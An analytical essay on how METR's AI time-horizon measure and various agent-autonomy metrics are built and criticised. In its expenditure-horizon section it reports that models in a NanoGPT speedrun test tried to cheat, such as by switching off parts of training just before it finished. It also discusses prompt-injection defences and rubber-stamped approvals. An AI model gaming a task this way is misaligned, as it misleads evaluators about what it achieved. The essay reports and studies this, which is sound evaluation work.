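Kwa and colleagues plotted the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fitted a straight line. Horizons grew from 2 seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to 110 minutes for o3 in 2025. The slope corresponds to a doubling every 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240. For the 80% horizons, the doubling time was 204 days.

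The interval for the doubling time is much narrower than those for individual models, because all the models attempt the same tasks. If the suite contains tasks that are unusually easy for AI systems, every horizon is too high, but the slope hardly changes. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, no variation moved the doubling time by more than 10%.

But an error that affects short and long tasks differently would change the slope. Kwa and colleagues repeated their analysis on SWE-bench Verified, which consists of real software problems with human times estimated for engineers who had spent a few hours with the code. The doubling time was around 70 days, compared with 143 days on METR's own tasks for models from 2024. They suspect the estimates were too low for the easiest problems, which would make the weaker models' horizons too short and the growth look too fast. ErnestScribbler raises a similar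 worry about METR's own suite. The trend could be wrong if stronger contractors tended to attempt the harder tasks, and the published data are not enough to check whether they did.

### Time Horizon 1.1

In January 2026, METR (2026) replaced the original suite with a larger one, Time Horizon 1.1. It added 73 HCAST tasks, removed 15 tasks and changed the wording or human time of 53 others, bringing the total to 228. The changed and removed tasks mostly had confusing descriptions or faulty scoring, or were easy for an agent to pass by cheating. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had measured human times for only five of the 31, and the rest have estimates.

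METR also moved its runs from Vivaria, its own software, to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute. On the old tasks, GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better under Vivaria, but METR attributes most of the differences between the old and new horizons to the change in tasks and to random variation.

The table gives 50% horizons in minutes, with 95% intervals in brackets. All values except those in the last row come from the January release and predate a correction that METR made in March.

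| Model | First suite (2025) | Time Horizon 1.1 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Not measured | 719 (about 300–3,960), after the correction |

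The additional long tasks narrowed the interval for Opus 4.5, whose upper end fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. The new suite also lowered the scores of older models and raised those of newer ones, which made the trend steeper. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, and the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, partly because METR did not retest GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 and kept their old values.

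METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, which it calls a natural result of adding tasks without a rigid selection rule. A doubling time therefore depends on the task suite as well as the models. Published horizons can also differ for a single model. For o3, Kwa and colleagues report about 110 minutes in a later version of their paper, while METR's January table lists 94 minutes on the first suite and 121 minutes on the new one.

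### The correction of March 2026

Until 3 March 2026, METR's fit contained a mistake. Besides matching the data, it included a penalty on steep slopes, which statisticians call regularisation. METR was maximising

$$10 \cdot \text{(fit to the data)} - \beta^2$$

when it had meant to maximise the fit alone. The penalty made every curve slightly too flat.

To see why this mattered most for strong models, suppose an agent succeeds on 90% of one-hour tasks and the fitted curve passes through that point. The curve falls to 50% at 9 hours with $\beta = 1$, but not until 15.6 hours with $\beta = 0.8$. For a weak agent that succeeds on only 10% of one-hour tasks, the flatter curve lowers the 50% horizon from 6.7 minutes to 3.8, so the mistake stretched the trend at both ends.

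Correcting the penalty lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. METR's published figure for Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 14 hours and 30 minutes to 11 hours and 59 minutes. The 80% horizons generally rose, because the penalty had made them too low for nearly all models.

METR then checked how much other reasonable choices would matter by fitting curves that allow for occasional failures on trivial tasks, curves with no preset shape, and curves with one slope shared by all models. For Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizon by a factor of 2. Most of the alternatives lowered the 50% horizons of recent models, by up to 35%. The shared-slope version best predicted results on task families left out of the fit, which suggests that the data are too sparse to estimate a separate slope for each model. This is a reason to be careful with individual estimates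 of $\beta$, such as 0.58 for Opus 4.5.

The choice of tasks affects the horizon more than the choice of curve. About 15% of the suite is public, and leaving out those tasks changes the 50% horizon by 5–10% for most models. For Opus 4.6, it cuts the horizon by 40%, to 7 hours and 11 minutes. The drop comes almost entirely from a few RE-Bench tasks. On four of them, Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86–100% of runs, while Opus 4.5 succeeded in at most 50%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR thinks the scores are probably legitimate. If so, a few long tasks can change the result this much for a model near the top of the suite's range.

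### The update of November 2026

By the spring of 2026, the suite had too few tasks that the best models could not complete. None of its tasks is longer than 30 hours. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May, it included a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

METR was also turning to the more specific question of whether AI models are speeding up AI research itself. Its September test of Claude Opus 5.5 used five tasks (METR, 2026). In one, the model took part in a constrained version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. Another used a dataset of conceptual arguments with ratings of their quality.

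*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) presents METR's evidence on public models and AI research, along with an updated time-horizon plot. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, the update adds tasks that are more open-ended and tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones. Some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but the models are weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding.

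Newsroom America says the original plot showed a doubling every four months, but Kwa and colleagues reported about seven. The four-month figure is close to the 131-day doubling time that METR calculated in January for models released since 2023.

Longer tasks should help with the missing upper limit, since strong models are more likely to fail some of them, but they also make human times harder to obtain. Timing three contractors on a two-hour task takes a working day in total, while a two-week task would take six weeks, even if all of them succeeded. Newsroom America describes the lengths of the new tasks as estimates. If the errors are as large as in the earlier suite, one in five of those estimates is wrong by more than a factor of four.

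In one task that needs judgement, the models had to design new AI evaluations. METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another such task, the models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

Kwa and colleagues used only tasks that a program could score. When METR's staff act as judges, someone has to decide how useful a design must be to count as a success, and different judges may disagree. A task that every model fails also can't be used to rank the models. It can only put a limit on all of them, and the value of that limit depends on knowing how long the task takes a person who succeeds.

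## Whether human completion time stands for a planning horizon

METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 has a 50% chance of finishing software tasks that take a skilled person nearly five hours. This would show that the model can plan nearly five hours ahead only if a five-hour task required a five-hour plan, and there are counterexamples in both directions.

A person who makes one move every three seconds needs about 51 minutes to solve a ten-disc Tower of Hanoi, but never has to look ahead if they know the rule for the smallest disc. In the four-in-a-row position that leads to a draw only through ten forced moves, a player needs a deep search to find those moves, even though playing them takes less than a minute.

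METR's rule that a task must be one connected piece of work excludes the most obvious kind of long task that needs little planning. But connected work can also need little planning. When each fix to a complicated system reveals a new problem, nobody can plan the later fixes in advance. An agent could finish the job by repeatedly running the program and correcting whatever error came up, without ever planning beyond the next edit.

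Some of the time humans take on a task has little to do with solving the problem. *Against the METR graph*, a critical essay by Witkin, cites METR's review of 50 recorded attempts by its contractors. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, the contractors often spent 25% to 75% of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. They also spent more than 25% of their time reminding themselves of relevant facts, such as how to do port forwarding. A language model reads instructions in seconds and probably knows those facts already, so it can save a good deal of human time without planning anything.

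### What METR claims for the measure

In January 2026, METR published a note in which one of the time-horizon paper's main authors corrects common misreadings. The horizon is the amount of serial human labour (work done one step after another) that an AI system can replace with a 50% success rate. It is not the length of time the system can work independently.

The author adds that horizons differ between domains by orders of magnitude, and puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at only about two minutes. A follow-up study found fairly similar horizons for mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for computer tasks that depend on vision. At that ratio, a model with a four-hour horizon in software would have a horizon of about two and a half to six minutes on visual tasks. The author attributes this gap to causes such as poor perception. Working from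 a screen presumably doesn't reduce a model's ability to plan, so its horizon can change enormously while that ability stays the same.

Even within software, tasks that take people longer aren't always harder for models. OpenAI found that the price of a task in SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, didn't correlate with models' success rates. Price should be a decent proxy for an engineer's hours, and a METR author doesn't know why the relationship doesn't hold there.

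Extrapolating to months or years is harder still, because all longer tasks in METR's suite are self-contained, while most human projects of that length involve other people. A three-year horizon could mean that a system can do a three-year project with a manager's usual feedback, or with none. The author says there is no right answer, since no task in the suite includes repeated exchanges with a person.

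### Whether longer tasks are harder

In Nguyen and Fithian's refit, difficulty for models barely changed between tasks that take a person 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. If planning ability limited the models, and longer tasks needed longer plans, the 30-minute tasks should be clearly harder. The refit changed the horizons most for systems that METR had placed between 2 and 15 minutes, and some of the new values fell outside METR's original 95% intervals.

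Nguyen and Fithian's other result is more damaging to the idea that the horizon measures planning. Their model estimates both a horizon in minutes and an ability score for each system. The score reflects success on all the tasks and has no natural unit. After rescaling, the scores matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly ($R^2 = 0.996$, where 1 is a perfect match), and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own corrected horizons did. They suggest that METR's method may inadvertently estimate ability rather than a length of time. If so, a rising horizon shows that models are getting better at the suite as a whole, but not whether the improvement comes from planning, knowledge or fewer slips. Discriminant validity would require evidence that the horizon separates these causes.

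Nguyen and Fithian also see no reason to expect a steady relationship between human time and difficulty above 30 hours, where the suite ends. Difficulty could flatten out again or rise steeply. METR's standard fit assumes a straight line, so it would not show either change.

### Ord's constant failure rate

An agent's horizon could also grow just because it makes fewer mistakes. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing during each minute of human work that a task contains. The probability of success on a task of length $t$ is then

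$$p(t) = 2^{-t/h}$$

where $h$ is the 50% horizon. It works like the half-life of a radioactive element. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's, so it can't reliably do a two-day task even though it could attempt each day's work separately.

In Ord's explanation, a long task is a chain of subtasks, and the agent has to succeed at all of them. With a horizon of 289 minutes, an agent has about a 0.24% chance of failing per minute of human work. Halving that rate doubles the horizon, much as a player who makes fewer errors can complete a taller Tower of Hanoi without looking further ahead.

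The model makes a prediction that we can check. Three stretches of work with an 80% chance of success each have a combined chance of $0.8^3 = 0.512$, so the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon. The exact ratio is

$$\frac{t_{80}}{t_{50}} = \frac{\ln 0.8}{\ln 0.5} \approx 0.322$$

Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered within the margin of error of his model's prediction. For Claude Opus 4.5, Ord's model predicts an 80% horizon of 93 minutes, but the reported figure was 27 minutes.

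METR's fitting mistake, which made 80% horizons too low for nearly all models until March 2026, may explain part of this gap, but probably not all of it. The prediction is 3.4 times the reported figure, while the alternative curves METR tried for Claude Opus 4.6 changed its 80% horizon by a factor of 2.

A constant failure rate doesn't fit people well either. In METR's data, people succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. A constant failure rate would imply about 6% success at 12 hours, but their actual success rate was above 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes. He also pointed out that the human curve pools people of different skill. Even if each person failed at a constant rate, the pooled success rate would fall more slowly than it would under a single constant failure rate.

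### Evidence that the failure rate falls

Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with the Weibull curve, which survival researchers use when a risk changes over time:

$$p(t) = e^{-(t/s)^{\kappa}}$$

Here $s$ sets the scale. If $\kappa = 1$, the risk is constant and the curve reduces to Ord's. The risk falls as the task goes on if $\kappa < 1$ and rises if $\kappa > 1$. Hamilton's estimates were below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the strongest ones, and about 0.37 for people. He took this as a sign that people who get past the first few minutes of a task rarely fail later, while AI agents keep failing at a higher rate.

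The result persuaded Ord to withdraw the assumption of a constant hazard rate in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. A falling rate narrows the gap between the predicted and reported 80% horizons for Opus 4.5. With $\kappa = 0.6$, a 50% horizon of 289 minutes gives an 80% horizon of about 44 minutes, and matching the reported 27 would take a $\kappa$ of about 0.48. For this reason, Ord had expected Opus 4.5 to have a more human-like $\kappa$, and was puzzled when Hamilton's fit gave it a value similar to other agents'.

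The choice of curve has little effect near the 50% success point but a large effect elsewhere. Hamilton found that the Weibull curve fitted better for seven models and METR's curve for another seven. But according to Ord, the 99% horizon is 20 times shorter with the Weibull curve than with METR's. He slightly prefers the Weibull curve because he thinks it was more plausible before seeing the data, but he accepts that the data aren't enough to determine which is right.

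### Why one curve cannot show how risk changes within a task

A falling risk might mean that an agent that starts well has understood the whole task, which would be evidence about planning. However, the fitted curve compares different tasks, and differences between them can also produce a falling risk.

Suppose that half of the tasks of every length are hard and half are easy, and that an agent has a half-life of one hour on the hard tasks and eight hours on the easy ones, with a constant risk of failure within each task. The agent will succeed on 71% of one-hour tasks and 25% of eight-hour tasks. A single constant rate fitted to the one-hour tasks would predict only 6% at eight hours. A researcher looking at the curve would therefore wrongly conclude that the risk falls during a task.

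Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025, and Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, worked out how far it goes. In Zhao's model, the chance of success on a task is

$$p = e^{-Z(t/s)^{k}}$$

where $Z$ is how hard that particular task is and $k$ describes how the risk changes within it. Zhao proves that a METR-style curve with slope $\beta$ can come from any value of $k$ that is at least $\beta$. For Opus 4.5, METR's figures gave a $\beta$ of about 0.58, so its curve is compatible with a falling risk ($k = 0.7$, say), a constant one ($k = 1$) and a rising one ($k = 2$). More precise measurement of the same curve would not narrow this down.

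Running the agent more than once on each task does help. If the runs are independent, the chance that two runs both succeed is

$$p^2 = e^{-2Z(t/s)^{k}} = e^{-Z\left(2^{1/k}\,t/s\right)^{k}}$$

The chance of succeeding twice on a task equals the chance of succeeding once on an equally hard task that is $2^{1/k}$ times as long. If the risk is constant ($k = 1$), two successes on a one-hour task are as likely as one success on a two-hour task. With $k = 2$, they are as likely as one success on a task of 1.4 hours, and with $k = 0.5$, on a task of four hours. This holds for every difficulty $Z$, so it also holds for the average over all tasks. The evaluator can therefore find $k$ by comparing the curve for one success with the curve for two, without knowing which tasks are hard.

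Zhao applied this to METR's published runs and found no model whose risk clearly fell within tasks. For the five strongest models on METR's first suite, the estimates pointed to a rising risk, even when Zhao compared only runs from different batches. On Time Horizon 1.1, the estimates also pointed to a rising risk for three of the five models that allowed this comparison. But when Zhao used only tasks with measured human times, he found no clear evidence of a rising risk for any of the ten strongest models.

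Much of this comes from how consistent agents are. Nguyen and Fithian report that 83% of the sets of repeated runs in METR's data were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% if each run's chance of success depended only on the model and the task's length. An agent that always solves some tasks and never solves others succeeds twice almost as often as once, which gives a high $k$.

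The method makes the demanding assumptions that runs of the same task are independent and that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length. To interpret $k$ as a change in risk during a task, we must also assume that a four-hour task resembles the first four hours of a longer one. We can't test that with METR's data, because each task appears at only one length. Without that assumption, a high $k$ may just mean that difficulty grows faster than human time. Zhao's paper is a single-author preprint, and Zhao says that AI assistants did much of the derivation and wrote the code, though he checked the results himself.

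Zhao proposes running an agent repeatedly on nested versions of one task. For the sales tax bug, one version could end when the tax function works, a longer one would also require correct invoices, and the longest would also require refunds for past customers. This would show whether an agent becomes more or less likely to fail after finishing the early parts. The runs alone couldn't distinguish a lack of foresight from other causes of late failure, such as losing track of a long transcript.

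### Objections to the human times

Witkin argues that METR's human times are too poor to support any meaningful conclusion. Each task has about three successful attempts, and many came from the same people, whom METR recruited mainly through its employees' professional networks. METR paid them $50 to $100 an hour, so a slower worker earned more.

The payments also included bonuses, which complicate that last point. Contractors received one bonus for success, and the fastest successful person on each task received another, equal to the hourly rate times everyone's average time. At $75 an hour and an average time of four hours, the speed bonus is $300, while an extra hour of work earns $75. Slowing down therefore benefits a contractor with no hope of being fastest, but not one who is likely to win the speed bonus. The scheme may have lengthened some completion times, though nobody has measured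 by how much.

Skill probably matters more. When METR tested tasks from its own code, the engineers who maintained that code were 5 to 18 times faster than the contractors. If the same were true of the whole suite, Opus 4.5's time horizon would shrink from 289 minutes to between 16 and 58. That is an extreme case, since most professionals don't maintain the code they are working on, but it shows why human time is a poor unit for planning. A bug needs the same fix, and the same parts of the program depend on that fix, whether a person takes two hours or ten minutes to find it.

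METR's note accepts that top engineers would be faster than its contractors. Its author considers the choices behind the human times reasonable but says other conventions could change the horizons by more than a factor of 1.25. The author adds that consistency mattered most because the paper's main result was the trend. METR gave Witkin no comment before the essay appeared.

Witkin replies that the errors may not be consistent. Experts might save much more time on long tasks than on short ones, which would make the growth in horizons look too fast. From GPT-2's 2 seconds to o3's 110 minutes, horizons doubled about 11.7 times. If the longest times were five times too long and the shortest were right, there would have been 9.4 doublings, and the doubling time would be about 260 days instead of 207. If the longest times were 18 times too long, it would be about 320 days. Growth would still be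 exponential in both cases. Trends over a year or two are much more sensitive to such errors. METR's author reports a colleague's concern that errors in the longest tasks, most of which have only estimated times, could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025.

In a discussion on Transformer, which published the essay, a reader pointed out that studies in other domains show similar growth. Witkin answered that those studies share the same faults, such as guessed human times and tasks that AI companies train for, and that the graph should not change anyone's mind at all. That goes too far, because the reanalyses by ErnestScribbler and by Nguyen and Fithian cast doubt on individual horizons but leave the long-run exponential trend in place.

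### Small samples and public tasks

The first suite had only 14 tasks that take people between one and four hours, the range in which the horizons of most leading 2025 models fell. Critics argue that a company could therefore raise its model's horizon substantially by training it on a few kinds of problem. Public descriptions show that many of the tasks in the lower range were cybersecurity contests or machine-learning exercises, which companies have other reasons to train for.

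Small samples also make it hard to tell models apart. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* objects that the confidence intervals of GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, although Sonnet was obviously more capable. In the January note, METR's author responds to this kind of objection that models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks, so a comparison between two models is somewhat more precise than their separate intervals suggest. But the author also says it makes little sense to care whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the last one, and does not know whether the true horizon of Opus 4.5 is 3.5 hours or 6.5.

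The larger suite of January 2026 addresses part of the criticism by adding long tasks. But the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 dropped sharply when METR left out the public tasks, so a few tasks can greatly affect a leading model's measured horizon.

### Unrealistic tasks and the 50% bar

METR's tasks are less messy than most real work. A program can score them, the environment rarely changes unless the agent changes it, and a single mistake is seldom costly to the outcome. The researchers graded their own tasks for messiness, and no model in the original study succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. Witkin thinks this should have been the headline result. The result is hard to interpret alone because the messier tasks may also be longer, which would explain some of the failures.

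METR listed these differences in the original paper, and the January note adds a reason they are hard to remove. Companies can train models on any task that a program can grade. To avoid overestimating real-world performance, METR would have to build more realistic training environments than the companies do.

An agent that can retry freely can use trial and error instead of predicting the consequences of its actions, as it would have to with only one attempt. A tidy task suite, in which few mistakes have serious consequences, therefore tests foresight less than one would expect from its long human completion times.

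The 50% success threshold became a public issue in May 2026, when METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart with a horizon of at least 16 hours. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objected that a graph requiring success only half the time does not show whether performance is reliable, and that it covers software rather than general intelligence. He also thinks much of the recent progress probably comes from tools such as code interpreters and verifiers rather than from larger models. If he is right, some of the growth in horizons comes from the scaffold and should not be credited to planning by the model.

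METR mostly agrees with the point about reliability. It reports the 50% horizon because it is the easiest level to estimate. The January note says that a 50% horizon of some length doesn't mean people can delegate all shorter tasks, since some jobs are worth automating only at 98% reliability or more. Measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each length range, and almost none of them could be faulty. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would be measured as zero.

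### Inferring human times from model results

Because timing people is slow and expensive, Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, estimate how long tasks take people from how models perform on them. They fit the psychometric ability model to results from METR's tasks and four other benchmarks, which gives each task a difficulty $b$. They then use METR's human times to convert difficulty into minutes:

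$$\log(\text{human time}) = \text{slope} \times b + \text{intercept}$$

The line fits METR's tasks well ($R^2 = 0.81$). Each extra unit of difficulty multiplies human completion time by about 2.26, so a task two units harder than a one-hour task should take a person about five hours.

A check of the method on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity contests with recorded human times, gave estimates within a factor of two of the recorded time for 92.3% of the tasks, but the correlation was moderate ($R^2 = 0.45$). Two language models consistently overestimated the times from task descriptions. The method can't reliably estimate the difficulty of tasks that no model has solved, so the check left them out, although these are the tasks evaluators most need to time as models improve.

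Liu and colleagues estimate that horizons double about every six months and that the best model they tested has a horizon of roughly two hours. They present the doubling time as independent confirmation of METR's trend, but it is only partly independent because their conversion to minutes uses METR's human times, and any systematic error in those would carry over. The method is more convincing as a cheap way to extend METR's scale to similar tasks.

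*BRIDGE* is less suitable for tasks of a different kind. Suppose a visual task takes a person five minutes but is as hard for models as a software task that takes a person three to eight hours, a gap of the size METR found for visual computer use. *BRIDGE* would then estimate that the visual task takes a person several hours. The estimate would be a useful measure of difficulty for models but wrong about how long people take. It would also not measure planning, because the method infers time from whether models succeed, regardless of why they fail.

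### Measuring money instead of time

METR (2026) has proposed another measure, the expenditure horizon, for work that has no fixed end point. It is the budget at which a person and an agent would achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more on smaller budgets, and the person on larger ones. Suppose an agent improves a program by 1% for $500 and then gets stuck, while a person needs $2,500 for each 1%. The agent's expenditure horizon is $2,500, because both will have achieved 1% at that budget.

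According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR estimated the human work behind records in the NanoGPT Speedrun, a model-training competition. It interviewed two leading contributors and also had a language model estimate the work for each record. Both methods gave about 16 hours for each 1% improvement, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. Most of the contributors' time went into ideas that failed, so those 16 hours were mostly search, and a person could not have planned them as a sequence of steps.

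Six models then worked alone from a recent record, each with up to $10,000 to spend per run. Their expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, GPT-5.5 improved the record by about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%. The models tried to cheat several times, such as by switching off parts of the training just before it finished. METR did not test newer models such as Claude Opus 5, and it considers the human cost very uncertain.

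Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimates that current models complete tasks at their 50% time horizon for roughly 3% of what a person would cost. This estimate is compatible with the speedrun result because the two concern different kinds of work. METR's time-horizon tasks have a fixed pass mark, so an agent can stop as soon as it succeeds. In the speedrun, each improvement makes the next one harder to find, and the agents stopped finding good ones before they had spent their budget.

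The expenditure horizon avoids assigning a human completion time to each task, but it still depends on an estimate of human labour, which was rough in this experiment. It also describes agents working alone. METR expects that a researcher who chooses well when to use an agent could outperform either one alone, but says that testing this would require a controlled experiment in which the same researchers work with and without AI.

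## Counting what an agent does without human intervention

METR's agents work alone until they finish a task or use up their budget, so a time horizon can't show how often an agent needs a person's help in everyday use. Counting those occasions, or timing how long the agent works between them, measures autonomy more directly. Engineers did both with robots and self-driving cars well before coding agents existed, and the problems they ran into now affect counts for AI agents too.

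### Neglect time and disengagements

In robotics, autonomy broadly means the ability to work for a long time without a human operator, according to Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*. In the early 2000s, robotics researchers turned this idea into a number called neglect time, which is how long a person can ignore a robot before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the person then needs to get the robot working well again. Together they give an estimate of how many robots one person can run:

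$$\text{number of robots} = \frac{\text{neglect time} + \text{interaction time}}{\text{interaction time}}$$

If a person can leave a robot alone for nine minutes and needs one minute to redirect it, that person can run ten robots at once. The estimate holds only for similar surroundings, because the same robot might work alone for nine minutes in an empty corridor but only thirty seconds in a collapsed building.

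Neglect time depends on how well the robot is performing, whereas many counts for AI agents ignore performance. Suppose a coding agent misreads a tax rule in its third minute and keeps editing for another forty. Its neglect time is three minutes, but timing it until it stops would give 43 minutes.

California applied a similar idea to cars. For about a decade, companies testing self-driving cars there had to report disengagements, the occasions when the system failed or the safety driver had to take over. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles reported that permit holders drove more than 9 million test miles in the year to November 2025. Ranking companies by miles per disengagement is misleading because a company that tests on quiet suburban streets will look better than one that tests in city traffic. A cautious driver who takes over early also raises the count, even if the car would have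 coped. A company could lower its count by telling drivers to wait longer, which would make the tests more dangerous.

The reports also leave out simulations and any driving under a deployment permit, which a company needs before it can offer its cars to the public. The figures therefore exclude the cars that companies trust most. A draft of new rules replaced the annual disengagement reports with reports of particular incidents, according to Transport Topics' *California Advances New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations*. California adopted new rules in April 2026, and Truck News' *California sets rules for testing, deployment of autonomous trucks* says reporting will focus on events such as system failures, hard braking and stuck vehicles.

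### Interventions per step

For AI agents, AlShikh, Sayed Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Outcome-Oriented, Task-Agnostic Evaluation of AI Agents*, propose an Autonomy Index:

$$\text{AIx} = 1 - \frac{\text{human interventions}}{\text{total steps}}$$

In their example, people intervene five times in a financial audit of 50 steps, so the index is 0.90.

Steps have no fixed size. One agent might open ten files with a single command, while another opens them one at a time and uses ten steps. If the second agent needs 100 steps for the same audit and people intervene at the same five points, its index is 0.95, although nobody did any less work. Pointless steps also raise the index, so an agent that reruns the same tests fifty times will score higher than one that runs them once.

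The formula also doesn't quite match its description, the proportion of steps completed without human intervention. If all five interventions happened during one difficult step, 49 of the 50 steps were completed without intervention, a proportion of 0.98, but the formula still gives 0.90.

Lassiter and Bent list two related rates, one per task and one per step. The rate per step divides all interventions by all steps across a set of tasks, so longer tasks count for more. Suppose an agent needs five interventions in a 10-step task and five in a 990-step task. The rate per step is 1%, which corresponds to an index of 0.99, whereas averaging the two tasks' indices gives about 0.75.

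Lassiter and Bent classify these rates as safety metrics and describe an intervention as a manual approval, a rollback or another corrective measure. It is unclear whether answering an agent's question counts as an intervention under that description. Two evaluators who disagree only on this point could give the same agent very different scores.

AlShikh and colleagues calculated their index for four types of agent from simulated data, without running any agents. They chose an average performance for each type based on the literature and expert opinion, then generated 3,000 task outcomes from probability distributions. The index values ranged from 0.85 to 0.93, but the ranking mostly repeats their assumptions. The experiment shows how to calculate the index, but not whether it predicts anything about real agents.

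### Completing a task with at most k interventions

An agent can have a perfect Autonomy Index and fail every task, as long as nobody intervenes. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, avoid this by counting only completed tasks. Their task completion rate at $k$ is

$$\text{TCR@}k = \frac{\text{tasks completed with at most } k \text{ interventions}}{\text{all tasks}}$$

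Suppose an agent attempts ten tasks. It completes four without intervention, two with one intervention each, one with three and one with eight, and fails the other two. TCR@0 is 40%, TCR@1 is 60% and TCR@3 is 70%. With unlimited interventions, the rate is 80%, the ordinary success rate. The curve shows how much the completion rate rises with each extra intervention allowed. How finely the agent divides its steps no longer affects the result, unless people have to approve each step.

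Kolluri and colleagues also add up the interventions on completed tasks and call the total the human-in-the-loop load. In the example, the load is $2 + 3 + 8 = 13$. This number is harder to interpret alone, because an agent that gives up on difficult tasks can have a low load.

These measures were developed for agents that may read malicious instructions hidden in emails or web pages, an attack known as prompt injection. A common defence is to ask the user before any consequential action, such as sending a message. The proposed alternative is software that labels data as trusted or untrusted and tracks where it goes. The agent can then act without approval if fixed rules show that the action is safe.

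The table gives results for one model, o3-mini, in four versions of the surrounding software. The tasks come from AgentDojo, a benchmark that includes banking, travel and office work.

| Software around o3-mini | Load | Completed with no approval (TCR@0) |
|---|---|---|
| Asks before every consequential action | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Labels data and asks only when an action would break a rule | 32.4 | 35.5% |
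| Also hides untrusted data from the model that plans | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Also tells the model the rules and lets it plan around them | About 17 | 59.1% |

The model is the same in every row, but the share of tasks it completes without approval more than doubles. These numbers therefore measure the software and its rules at least as much as the model.

Part of the gain in the last row comes from changing what the user is asked to approve. For example, an agent told to carry out a ten-item to-do list from an email could ask for approval ten times, or ask the user once to vouch for the email and then do everything on the list. The load falls from ten to one, but checking a whole email takes more attention than approving one action. If the user overlooks a malicious item in the list, the agent will carry that out too.

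No people took part in these experiments. Kolluri and colleagues counted the actions that would have needed approval and assumed that a person would have approved them. They point out that real users tire of frequent requests and start approving them without looking. Such approvals raise the count without providing oversight.

### Turn length in Claude Code

Another approach is to time the agent. Anthropic's February 2026 study of Claude Code measured the length of turns. A turn starts when Claude begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over several months. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45.

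Anthropic argues that better models can't fully explain this rise, because it was smooth, and if capability alone were driving it, turn length would jump with each new release. The argument has some force, since the published curve averages over only seven days and would still show such jumps. But users may need weeks to discover what a new model can do, so a sudden gain in ability could produce a gradual rise in turn length.

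Anthropic calls turn length an imperfect proxy for autonomy. A faster model does the same work in less time. For example, Anthropic offers a mode of Claude Opus 4.6 that generates output 2.5 times as fast, so a 45-minute turn spent entirely on generating output would last 18 minutes, even though the agent would do just as much without human intervention. Subagents, copies of the model that work on parts of a task at the same time, also shorten turns. Harder tasks lengthen turns, and so does wasted time, such as half an hour spent repeating a failing command.

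The mix of users also affects the percentiles. The longest turns have become somewhat shorter since mid-January, and Anthropic suggests this is partly because the number of Claude Code users doubled by mid-February. If the new users doubled the number of turns and all their turns were short, the new 99.9th percentile would be the old 99.8th, even if the original users hadn't changed their behaviour. Anthropic also suggests that people returned from holiday hobby projects to more tightly defined work.

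Outsiders can't easily check these figures because Anthropic has usage data that nobody else has, as the newsletter Latent Space points out. Other companies can collect records from their own customers, but they may define a turn differently. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* also uses data from Claude Code and defines a turn as a run of consecutive interactions "bounded by human input". If a user approves three commands while the agent fixes the tax bug, the work could be one turn or four, depending on whether an approval counts as input.

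### Approvals, interruptions and questions

The average number of interventions per session, which fell from 5.4 to 3.3 among Anthropic's staff, depends on how people divide their work into sessions. If staff had started opening a new session for each small job, the average could have fallen even if they supervised Claude just as closely.

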